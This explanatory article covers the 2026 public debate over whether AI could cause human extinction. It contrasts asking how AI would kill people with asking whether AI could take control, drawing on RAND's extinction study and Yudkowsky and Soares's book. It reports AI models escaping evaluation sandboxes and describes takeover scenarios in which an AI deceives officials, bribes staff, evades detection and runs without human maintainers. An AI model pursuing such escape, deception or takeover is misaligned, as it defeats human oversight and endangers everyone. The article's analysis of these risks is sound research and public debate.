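# "How would AI kill us?" and whether the capability to take control is the better question

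## The question and the two ways of answering it

In September 2026 a dispute that AI researchers had carried on among themselves for more than a decade, over the claim that AI could cause human extinction, reached the general public. Most people who hear the claim ask how software would kill everyone, and they expect the answer to involve a weapon, such as a virus, a missile or an army of robots. Some of the researchers who make the claim reply that the method matters little, and that people ought to ask whether AI systems could become capable enough to take control of the world from humans. Critics answer that nobody can check a danger unless someone states how it would happen.

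The question arose after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, most of that time at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his thread, in which he wrote that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Two days after the announcement, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that it had received more than 150 million views.

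Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, then backed him in public. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

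Newspapers presented the two statements together, though they differ. Coxon reported what his colleagues believe and gave a date, the end of the decade, but no probability. Hubinger gave his personal estimate of the probability over a longer period. Both said that the models available at the time could not do it.

Reporters asked how AI would kill us. The day after the resignation, Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which includes the line "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" The same week, Hindustan Times ran *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal explainer. Later that month, Toby Walsh, a professor in Sydney, ranked five scenarios in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN report from 17 September that Scripps News also carried, Brown (2026) asked how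 any software could kill 8.3 billion "flesh-and-blood people" in a decade.

Coxon admitted that he found this hard to answer. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". His thread did list abilities. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes Coxon's prediction that there would soon be superhuman systems able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Coxon also told CNN that nobody need fear extinction from the current models because they are "not intelligent enough to outsmart us" to the necessary degree. The press had asked about a method, but these remarks are about AI's strength relative to ours.

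### Two questions

The question in the headlines amounts to asking by what steps AI would kill us. This is the pathway question. A pathway is a stated chain of physical events by which AI would cause mass death, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Coxon's remarks to CNN concern the control question, which is whether AI systems could gain control over humans and keep it against resistance.

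A person can answer either one without the other. Suppose that a supermarket chain buys the empty lot across the road from a corner shop. The shopkeeper looks at the chain's money, suppliers and staff and concludes that it could put her out of business. She has no idea whether the end would come through cheap milk, longer hours or free parking. Her nephew, who once worked in retail, can tell her in order how a big shop ruins a small one: it sells bread and milk below cost, it takes the morning trade, and it waits for the small shop to miss a rent payment. He has no idea whether this particular chain can afford to sell at a loss for a year. She has answered the equivalent of the control question and he the equivalent of the pathway question. (She has also seen other shops close, whereas nobody has seen an AI take over a country. How much that matters is part of the dispute.)

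The same distinction applies to AI. Someone may believe that a sufficiently capable system could overpower humanity without having a view on what would then kill people. A virologist may be able to describe how an engineered virus would spread through every continent and still doubt that an AI could get one made and released.

AI could also kill us without taking control of anything. The Wall Street Journal explainer sorts the fears into loss of control and human misuse, in which a malicious person uses a capable AI, for instance to create new viruses. CityNews describes a misuse scenario from the research organisation RAND in which humans oversee and carry out a bioweapon attack. That scenario fully answers the question of how AI would kill us without raising the question of whether AI can take control.

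### What the words mean

In much of the September argument, people used the same words to mean different things. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complained that people mean very different things by "existential risk", though he granted that Hubinger's "kill all humans" was clear.

Extinction means the death of every human. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of the danger, told CNN that he means "the last human drawing the last breath". This is a far stronger claim than mass death or the collapse of civilisation. A plague that killed 99 per cent of 8.3 billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would leave 83 million alive. Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, also distinguishes ending civilisation from killing everyone.

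Survey figures often combine extinction with outcomes that people would survive. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) cites Hubinger's number alongside a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly severe outcomes", and 10 per cent when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. The 10 per cent figure includes outcomes that people would survive, while Hubinger's similar figure does not.

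Takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans, whether or not anyone dies. Disempowerment is broader and means any lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. A takeover would cause it, but so might a slow handover that nobody objected to at the time. The Wall Street Journal explainer uses the film "WALL-E" to illustrate a slow handover, in which people cede one decision after another to machines until they no longer understand where they are heading. It also mentions speculation that AI systems might keep humans as pets, in which case humanity would survive but have no say over its fate.

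A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and research. Journalists tend to use the word more loosely. CNA defines it as AI that is more capable than humans, and CityNews treats it as another name for artificial general intelligence, a term most researchers reserve for a system that roughly matches people in all areas. The difference matters because a system that only matched a competent professional would give much weaker grounds for expecting a takeover. Coxon's phrase was "self-improving superintelligence". He and many others expect such a system to come about through self-improvement, in which an AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does the next round of research faster.

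The last two terms are capability and propensity, which people mix up in everyday speech. Capability is what a system can do if it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. The supermarket chain may have the capability to ruin the corner shop but no propensity to do so, because it wants the lot for a warehouse.

An AI's capability and its inclination are hard to observe separately. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in support of Coxon that models from several developers had recently "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies without anyone asking them to. An event like that is evidence of both, since the models were able to break out and, in that setting, did. When a model stays inside its environment, its good behaviour alone doesn't show whether it lacked the skill or the inclination to leave.

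### Four steps

The claim that AI will take over and kill everyone is really four claims in a row.

1. Someone builds an AI of the relevant kind, usually a superintelligence.
2. That AI could take control from humans and keep it.
3. It would try to.
4. Every human dies as a result.

All four have to hold, so the probability of the whole is a product. Write B for the building of such an AI, C for its capability to take control, T for its trying and D for the deaths:

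P(extinction by takeover) = P(B) × P(C given B) × P(T given B and C) × P(D given B, C and T)

If each of the four steps has a 50 per cent chance, the total is about 6 per cent. For the total to reach 10 per cent, each step would need a chance of about 56 per cent if all four were equal, and no step could be below 10 per cent even if they differed. Hubinger did not present his estimate in this form, and a figure for AI killing all humans by any means could also include misuse. But the arithmetic shows where two people with very different totals might disagree. One may accept every step except that someone will build a superintelligence soon, while the other takes that step for granted and doubts that the superintelligence would have any reason to attack.

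The control question is about C, which is whether an AI system, once built, could take control from people who resist. A firm yes would not settle whether the system would ever try, or whether anybody would die if it succeeded.

The pathway question is mainly about D, since answering it means describing the events that end in deaths. It also concerns C if the killing is a means of taking control rather than something that happens afterwards. For example, if an AI releases a plague to kill the people who could switch it off, the plague is part of the takeover. A biologist who shows that the plague would fail has then ruled out one way of gaining control.

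The order is different in "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the Wall Street Journal's summary, superintelligent systems first marginalise people and only decide to exterminate them by the mid-2030s. By then the systems already hold power, so doubts about the weapon would be a reason to question whether everyone dies, but not whether people lose control.

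Knowing how an AI would kill us, or whether it could take control, doesn't tell us whether anyone will build a superintelligence (B) or whether it would try to take control (T). B is a matter for forecasts of AI progress. T depends on what training does to a system's goals, and an AI could be strong enough to take control, and have a workable way to do it, without being inclined to try.

### Where the dispute came from

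The best-known illustration of the danger comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paper-clip factories. The example explains why a system might destroy people without hating them, but it includes no weapon and assumes that the system has the power to destroy them.

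Bostrom discussed the capability to take control in his book "Superintelligence" (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership. He described a takeover in which the system improves itself, prepares in secret, and then acts openly once humans can no longer stop it. For the open phase he suggested weapons such as nerve gas or insect-sized robots, released by tiny factories spread across the globe, but he warned against relying on these examples because a superintelligence could probably think of something more effective.

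Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did much the same in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a long list of reasons for expecting disaster. His recurring example is an AI that e-mails DNA sequences to firms that make biological molecules to order, gets someone to mix what arrives, and so obtains microscopic machines that can spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what a powerful intelligence could do, not as a forecast of what it would do.

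The statement with the most distinguished signatories does not specify how AI would cause extinction, or whether it would have to take control first, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a 22-word sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) quotes it. Pandemics and nuclear war are comparisons here, though a reader could easily take them for the ways AI would cause extinction.

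In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a book for general readers whose case rests on the gap in ability between a superintelligence and humanity, more than on any one weapon. When CNN asked Soares a year later how AI would kill us, it also went to critics such as Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it.

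## The case for demanding a pathway

Khlaaf's remark about falsifiability concerns method, but she and other critics also have a practical objection. Software cannot kill anybody by itself. Something physical has to kill a person, such as a virus, a blast, heat or hunger, and someone or something has to cause it. This has to happen in the physical world, where materials run out, machines break and neighbours notice odd deliveries. The critics think people who predict our extinction should explain how an AI would overcome these obstacles, and they suspect that anyone who tried would discover how many there are.

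In the CNN report that Scripps News carried, Brown compared the prediction that AI could exterminate us within a decade with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can ask whether SpaceX has a working vehicle for the trip or a lander, and it has neither. The AI prediction has an equally definite date, but it doesn't include a list of parts to ask about.

### Obstacles in the physical world

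Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that making a virus is like building with Lego without the instructions. The pieces must be assembled in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right surroundings, and one piece out of place ruins the whole. He said that if a good design were enough, drug design would be very easy. Pharmaceutical companies have money and skilled staff and can work legally, yet most of their drug candidates fail. An AI trying to make a biological weapon would face the same difficulties and would also have to hide its work.

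Xing also argues that laws, police and supply-chain controls are why we don't see chemical weapons "all over the place", even though blueprints for them are on the open internet. The record mostly supports him. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, but when it released a nerve agent it had made on the Tokyo underground in 1995, the attack killed a little over a dozen people, far short of mass death. Still, the police have only ever had to stop other humans, so their record doesn't show how they would do against something much cleverer.

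Two people CNN interviewed thought that an AI could get round these obstacles. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote "AI 2027", pointed out that many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. He found it easy to imagine a smarter system tricking one of them into making and releasing a virus. Soares thought that a self-improving AI might not need to trick anyone and could work in an autonomous biological laboratory. Larsen's scenario answers part of Xing's case, since a scientist at a real institute has lawful access to equipment, but the work would be just as hard. Soares's scenario requires a laboratory that runs without people, which someone would have to build first.

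On nuclear weapons, Khlaaf told CNN that nuclear facilities are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet, and that engineers build them to much stricter standards than ordinary software. She cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, which somebody had to bring in on a USB drive. Stuxnet also shows the limit of this protection, since one person with a drive was enough to cross the air gap.

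Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complained that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons or even worry about them. He accepts that AI makes some existing threats worse, including nuclear war, but thinks the danger still lies in the weapons we already have, not in an imagined future AI. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar comparison about biology. *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz's New York Times report from the week of Coxon's resignation, quotes him as saying that between an AI that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions and a virus that does so, "it is no contest. The worry is the virus."

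CNN's answer on robots is less convincing. Soares worries about robots becoming able to build the power stations and factories needed to make more robots, because people could then no longer count on switching the robots off. Brown replied that Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling his Optimus robot, let alone for having the robots build one another. Those delays are a good reason to doubt Musk's schedule, but they are weak evidence about what several companies might manage in ten years.

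### What a government can act on

Xing doesn't mind if people appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence in casual conversation, or even in a debate. But for legislation and regulation, he said, "we have to establish this chain of physical evidence", with measurable consequences.

A formula from ordinary risk analysis helps to explain why. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes it as

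R = H × E × V

where R is the risk, H the probability of some hazard, E the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Consider a town on a river. An engineer can find out how often the water rises two metres (H), what the houses on the low ground are worth (E) and how much of that value a flood would destroy (V). The mayor can then act on any of the three, by building a dam upstream, moving people uphill or raising the floors.

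Benthall observes that the exposure in extinction by AI is as large as it could be, covering every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. But the only hazard he can identify is "AI", a word he thinks is far too imprecise. This gap matters more here than it would for the river, because E is so enormous that even tiny guesses for H and V give a huge risk, and the formula would then justify almost any expense. A legislator has good reason to want a basis for those two numbers, and it is hard to identify one without a pathway.

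In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 7 October 2026), Ball was dismayed at how little anyone had questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. He thought people assumed that those who make the technology must know best. He describes a BBC Newsnight interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames an industry that has been allowed to set the terms of the debate.

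A pathway is useful here even if one doubts what Ball says about the industry. If the claim is only that a superintelligence could kill us, the presenter can check it only with other AI researchers, but if the claim is that it would use a virus or a missile, she can call a virologist or Herbert Lin. The best reason to ask for a pathway may be that it lets people outside the field find mistakes that people inside it would miss.

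### RAND's attempt to find one

The most thorough attempt to answer the pathway question comes from RAND, which became known during the cold war for its work on preventing nuclear catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, a scientist there, proposed the project and carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician. RAND published the result, "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", in May 2025, and Vermeer described the project in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

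The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. A single good counterexample would refute it. They defined extinction as the death of every last person, which excluded the collapse of civilisation, and asked only whether an AI could kill us, not whether it would want to. Then they took three dangers commonly regarded as existential, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, and worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone by each.

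The RAND researchers considered several ways AI might cause a nuclear launch. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes this part of the study at length. A government might include AI in its decision-making chain. An AI might deceive decision-makers with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might gain control of the systems without authorisation. Khlaaf's air gap is an obstacle only to the last of these, since in the other two cases humans either let the AI in or give the order themselves.

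But the team found that even a launch of all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. There are too many people in too many places to target, and too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Explosions over the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. CNN's report describes nuclear weapons as "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life", but that understanding appears to be wrong. The finding rests on the number of warheads and the size of the Earth, so a cleverer attacker wouldn't change it.

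Pathogens worried the team more. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 3,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people alive, a disease would have to kill all but about one in every 2.8 million. No natural plague has come close. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100 per cent.

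The AI would then still have to find and kill the isolated communities that the disease had not reached, which would require either human helpers or robots capable of general work. Meanwhile, the pandemic would be killing the people who run the power stations and data centres, so the systems the AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility."

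The most surprising result came from deliberate heating, in which someone manufactures enough gases with an extreme warming effect to make the Earth uninhabitable. The team called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They could not see what AI would add, since humans could in principle do the same without it. They were also sure that nobody could do it by accident, because someone would have to hide production on that scale from observers for a long time.

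The team also considered an attacker using several methods together. A pathogen would not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors gathered, and a small remaining population would be vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This somewhat weakens the reassurance about nuclear weapons, because they could complete an extinction that something else began even if they may be unable to cause one alone.

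So the findings weakened the hypothesis. Vermeer's summary is that killing all of us would be very hard for an AI, though not impossible, and the report states that extinction is not plausible unless someone is deliberately trying to cause it. Later retellings go further. L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that the researchers thought extinction probably should be ruled out, a much stronger claim than they made about pathogens. Vermeer has also become blunter since, and the same column quotes him calling forecasts of extinction "prophecies".

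The study ends with a list of what an AI would need in every one of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to work through key cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that run machinery
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it, and to avoid detection

The objective on this list is a matter of propensity, and the other three items are capabilities. None of them is a specific means of killing, such as a virus, missile or gas. An AI that could run our machinery, deceive us without our noticing and operate without our help would have much of what it needs to take control. The team set out to answer the pathway question and ended up answering something close to the control question.

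They might not have reached that conclusion without working through a specific scenario, though. People who think only about how intelligent a system is can easily overlook its need to survive without human maintainers. That need becomes obvious when they trace a pandemic week by week and ask who is still working in the power station.

A month after the study came out, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team gave no reason why a future AI would use only these three methods. It also objected that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million people. The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

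This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the study to show that AI cannot take over, a question the team did not examine. But the Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because the German army was already in the country when the bombs fell, and the Dutch had good reason to believe that it could destroy more cities. The example shows how few deaths may be enough to force a surrender once the attacker has such an army, but not how an AI would get the equivalent of one. Readers who commented on the reply also wanted to know how, and one wrote that the reply "could have done with a concrete example". Even so, the Observatory praised the study for concentrating on what AI would be able to do.

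### A pathway that did not hold up

For years the best-known concrete example was Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria", a kind of microscopic machine. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated whether anyone could build them. The physicist found no scientific use of the phrase and traced it to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky.

The idea behind the phrase is older and more serious. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that factories the size of molecules could assemble materials piece by piece. If each factory could build another, their number would keep doubling. In the early 2000s, a small group called the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to begin with diamond, which is strong enough for tiny moving parts. The group wanted to push each piece into place by mechanical force, whereas chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules bump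 into one another. They hoped to have factories on the market by 2030.

The group's first task was to pick up two carbon atoms with a tool and place them on a diamond surface. At that scale, the tool has to form a chemical bond with the atoms to hold them, then break the bond to release them. In the group's early simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed to release the atoms four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. If two tools touched, they would fuse and become useless. In a later simulation, the germanium tip worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

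Only one experimental team ever joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He told titotal that they spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. Nobody can reliably place atoms on a surface they can't see, so the team moved to silicon, which is easier to work with. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

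titotal guessed that factories of this kind, if possible at all, were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. Moriarty also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010. Another critique, *grey goo is unlikely*, raises problems that don't depend on diamond. For instance, very small objects can't keep one part hot and another cold, so a microscopic machine could not melt its material as a 3D printer does. And a machine made of scarce elements would run short of them, as algae and bacteria often run short of iron.

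Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on "AI 2027", replied under the article that it missed the main point. He agreed that ordinary human science probably would not develop the technology in our lifetimes, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do so in a few years. He put the chance that some very powerful kind of nanofactory would appear at about 50 per cent, and the chance that it would be made of diamond-like material at about 5 per cent.

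The two turned out to agree on a lot. Titotal gave a diamond version of such a factory a 0 to 10 per cent chance of being possible even in principle, but was more than 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria could exist if the builder could use any material.

Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed about how long the experiments would take. Titotal argued that an AI that relied on people in a laboratory would have to work at their pace, and that an AI that wanted to do without them would first need people to build it an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thought that the people would only be doing the manual work, and that a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants" might build an automated laboratory in a year or two. Titotal answered that somebody in that nation would surely tip off the rest of the world, and questioned why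 AIs that could control people's minds would need nanotech.

By this stage the argument had little to do with chemistry. AIs that command an obedient nation have already taken control of a country, so asking whether they could reach that point is asking whether they could take control.

Yudkowsky's defenders usually say he meant the machines only as an illustration, and that a superintelligence would find a better method. This is partly right, because the failure of one method doesn't show that all the others fail. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the LessWrong copy of the article, titotal denied having claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

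But Yudkowsky offered the example as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not just as an illustration. If nobody can build the machines, or if building them takes decades of slow experiments, then that lower bound is wrong and he needs a different one. If the argument would be just as strong without the example, then the example never supported it, and readers who found the danger more believable because the machines sounded so specific have no reason to keep that added confidence.

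### Answering "But how?" directly

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, thought that people who ask how AI would kill us deserve an answer. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they wrote that a person who brings up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity can seem "fantastical or aberrant", even when everyone privately finds them plausible. They hoped that describing these scenarios openly would make them easier to prevent.

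By omnicide they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort the possibilities by asking whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, who. This gives five categories, and because a killing either has an intention behind it or doesn't, they claim that every case falls into at least one. They offer a story for each:

- Nobody intends it. Machines take over the work and then the votes, farmland goes to solar panels because that pays better, and people starve.
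- States intend it. Countries hand their defence to huge fleets of drones with fixed rules for retaliation, and one violation sets off another until the war is worldwide.
- Institutions intend it. Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases pathogens while keeping the vaccine as a bargaining chip.
- Individuals intend it. People who want humanity gone rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works.
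- An AI intends it. It gets hold of a more capable system by bribing and frightening an employee, and the two win a war with the help of human allies. They build an economy that needs no people, and then they use the people as raw material.

These stories explain who would do it much better than they explain how. When the plotters in the fourth story act, it says only that most or all humans die in the attacks and the conflicts that follow. Xing would not accept that as a chain of physical evidence. The words "almost all" are also imprecise. By RAND's arithmetic, a war that killed 99.99 per cent of us would count as omnicide and still leave hundreds of thousands of people alive.

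The taxonomy does show that many of the answers to "But how?" have little to do with an AI seizing power. In the stories about states, institutions and individuals, the intention to kill comes from humans. Someone who asked only whether an AI could take control would miss all three. In the last story, a large part of humanity dies in the war, but the AIs exterminate the survivors only after they hold power and have robots to keep everything running, much as in "AI 2027". That order of events meets RAND's requirement about maintainers.

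Critch and Tsimerman propose no remedies. They point out that someone has to hold any power that could prevent omnicide, and that who should hold it is a political question. But they do say that each category calls for different preventive measures.

### Where a defence can go

A pathway is useful in practice because people can put an obstacle at each step. RAND's nuclear scenarios suggest keeping AI out of the decision to launch and giving commanders a way to check warnings without relying on the same computers. In the scenario with the gases, the attacker has to hide a vast industrial effort, which inspectors could look for. Detailed proposals already exist for countering pathogens. Axios mentions a separate RAND report with nine measures to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, including tighter controls and safeguards.

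Such obstacles work whoever is behind the attack. RAND sorted the danger by weapon, while Critch and Tsimerman sorted it by intention, and the same weapon can serve several intentions. Pathogens appear in the story about the robotics company, but a state, a cult or an AI could use them too. A supplier that refuses to sell dangerous materials without proof of a legitimate purpose makes an attack harder for all of them. This precaution also helps protect us if superintelligence never arrives, so people who disagree completely about AI can support it.

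Other defences depend on knowing who the attacker is. Broad and Metz point out that "plain old deterrence" can protect us from deliberate threats. It works on governments because they have cities and people to lose. It would do little against Critch and Tsimerman's plotters, who want everyone dead, including themselves, and nobody knows whether an AI would have anything we could threaten.

All of these measures protect us only against methods that somebody has thought of. Soares told CNN that he is not worried about an AI that takes our nuclear weapons. He fears one that "can start from almost nothing" and still end up with nuclear weapons of its own, or something more advanced. No supplier or inspector can watch for a weapon that nobody has described, so a government that shared his worry would have to focus on the AI itself.

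## The case for asking about control instead

People may reasonably ask why they should fear a weapon that nobody can describe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". They compare what a superintelligence and humanity could each do in a conflict, and conclude that humanity would lose. In their view, we can predict this outcome even though nobody can know in advance how the superintelligence would win.

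This is why Soares could tell CNN, in a report Scripps News carried, that the AI he fears "does not need to take our nukes". The air gap Khlaaf points to may well protect the missiles, but it would not protect us from such an AI.

### The argument step by step

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the outline of the book's case, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

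1. An AI can affect the physical world even though it runs on a computer.
2. A superintelligence would be a far better strategist than we are.
3. A far better strategist finds moves that its opponent cannot foresee and therefore cannot block.
4. So a superintelligence would beat us in a conflict, and we can know this without knowing how.

Software can clearly affect the physical world through the internet, which connects it to machines and people. An AI could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or blackmailing them. AI Frontiers repeats the book's example of @Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on X, which asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its audience. Nobody had much reason to stop those donations, but an AI trying to buy something dangerous would have to get past a seller, a bank and perhaps the police.

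The premise about strategy is true by definition if the AI is a superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would beat us. A human takes about 20 years to grow up, while an AI can copy itself almost at once, and the copies would think faster than people and never need a rest. Holden Karnofsky makes a related argument from numbers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*. But it isn't true by definition that these advantages would be enough. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) points out that an AI could far outperform the best individual workers and still not outperform the best human organisations, which would have good technology and perhaps AI of their own.

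The argument depends mostly on the claim about unforeseen moves. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with the example of humans, who came to dominate the Earth through intelligence. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

Soares also defends the claim in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he says that the laws of physics have turned out to be "full of exploitable hacks", such as nuclear fission. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, in the book's online supplement, gives the similar example of the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned about the atomic bomb. Few people had foreseen the bomb, so it is a good example of a decisive move that surprises the other side. But it took three years and more than 100,000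 workers to build, so it doesn't show that such a move can start from almost nothing.

Soares replies to this sort of objection that the quality of the thinking is what holds back a decisive technology. He expects that 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers would let him do a lot that a million hours from six-year-olds would not. Carlsmith finds that comparison fairly convincing but is less sure of Soares's claim that powers of this kind arrive suddenly. He gives the example of aeroplanes, which flew only hundreds of feet in 1903 and could not cross the Atlantic until years later.

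The chapter's title is about losing, and getting from losing to everybody dying takes a further step. Soares gave one on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

### Predicting the winner of a chess game

Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish, a chess program, to show that a result can be predictable when the moves are not. Someone playing against it doesn't know which moves it will make, but can be sure of losing.

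Chess players have a way of putting a number on this. Each has an Elo rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose, and changes more when the result is a surprise. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the players have equal ratings, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 99 points and might drop the last one through two draws.

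*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at about 3700 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. That lead of 818 points gives Stockfish an expected score of just over 0.99 against the highest-rated human, though the comparison is rough because chess programs earn their ratings mainly by playing one another. Stockfish still has weaknesses. One reader commented that people can solve some composed puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep, where every move is forced, while programs get lost in the branches. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because it shows that a player can have blind spots and still win nearly every time.

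The formula does not contain a single chess move. Anyone who knows d can predict the result, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to make the same kind of prediction about a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. In chess, three things make it safe:

- Both players know all the rules, and neither can make a kind of move that the other has never heard of.
- Both start with the same pieces. A strong player who gives some away at the start can lose to a much weaker one.
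- There is a record of past games, and the ratings are calculated from it.

None of these carries over directly. Nobody knows all the rules of the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes our position worse, because the cleverer side may discover rules that we don't know. But the world is also full of chance, and a commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argues that in such conditions greater intelligence may help only on average, over a long time. A genius, in the commenter's example, could hardly predict the weather a year from now better than anyone else. A struggle for control of the world might happen only once, so greater intelligence might not decide it.

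The two sides would also start from unequal positions, since humans own the land, the power stations and the weapons. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess in less than 24 hours and then decisively beat Stockfish. Its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, but only if both sides started from equal positions.

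The lack of past results to measure from matters most. The rating difference d in the formula comes from thousands of results, but humanity has never competed against a superintelligence, so any value for d is a guess. The size of the lead also matters a lot. A player who is 100 points ahead has an expected score of only 0.64, which is too low to be confident of a win when civilisation is at stake. The chess example shows that people can sometimes be confident about a result without knowing the moves. Whether we can be that confident about AI depends on how far ahead it would be, and we can't learn that from chess.

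### Why nobody can name the method

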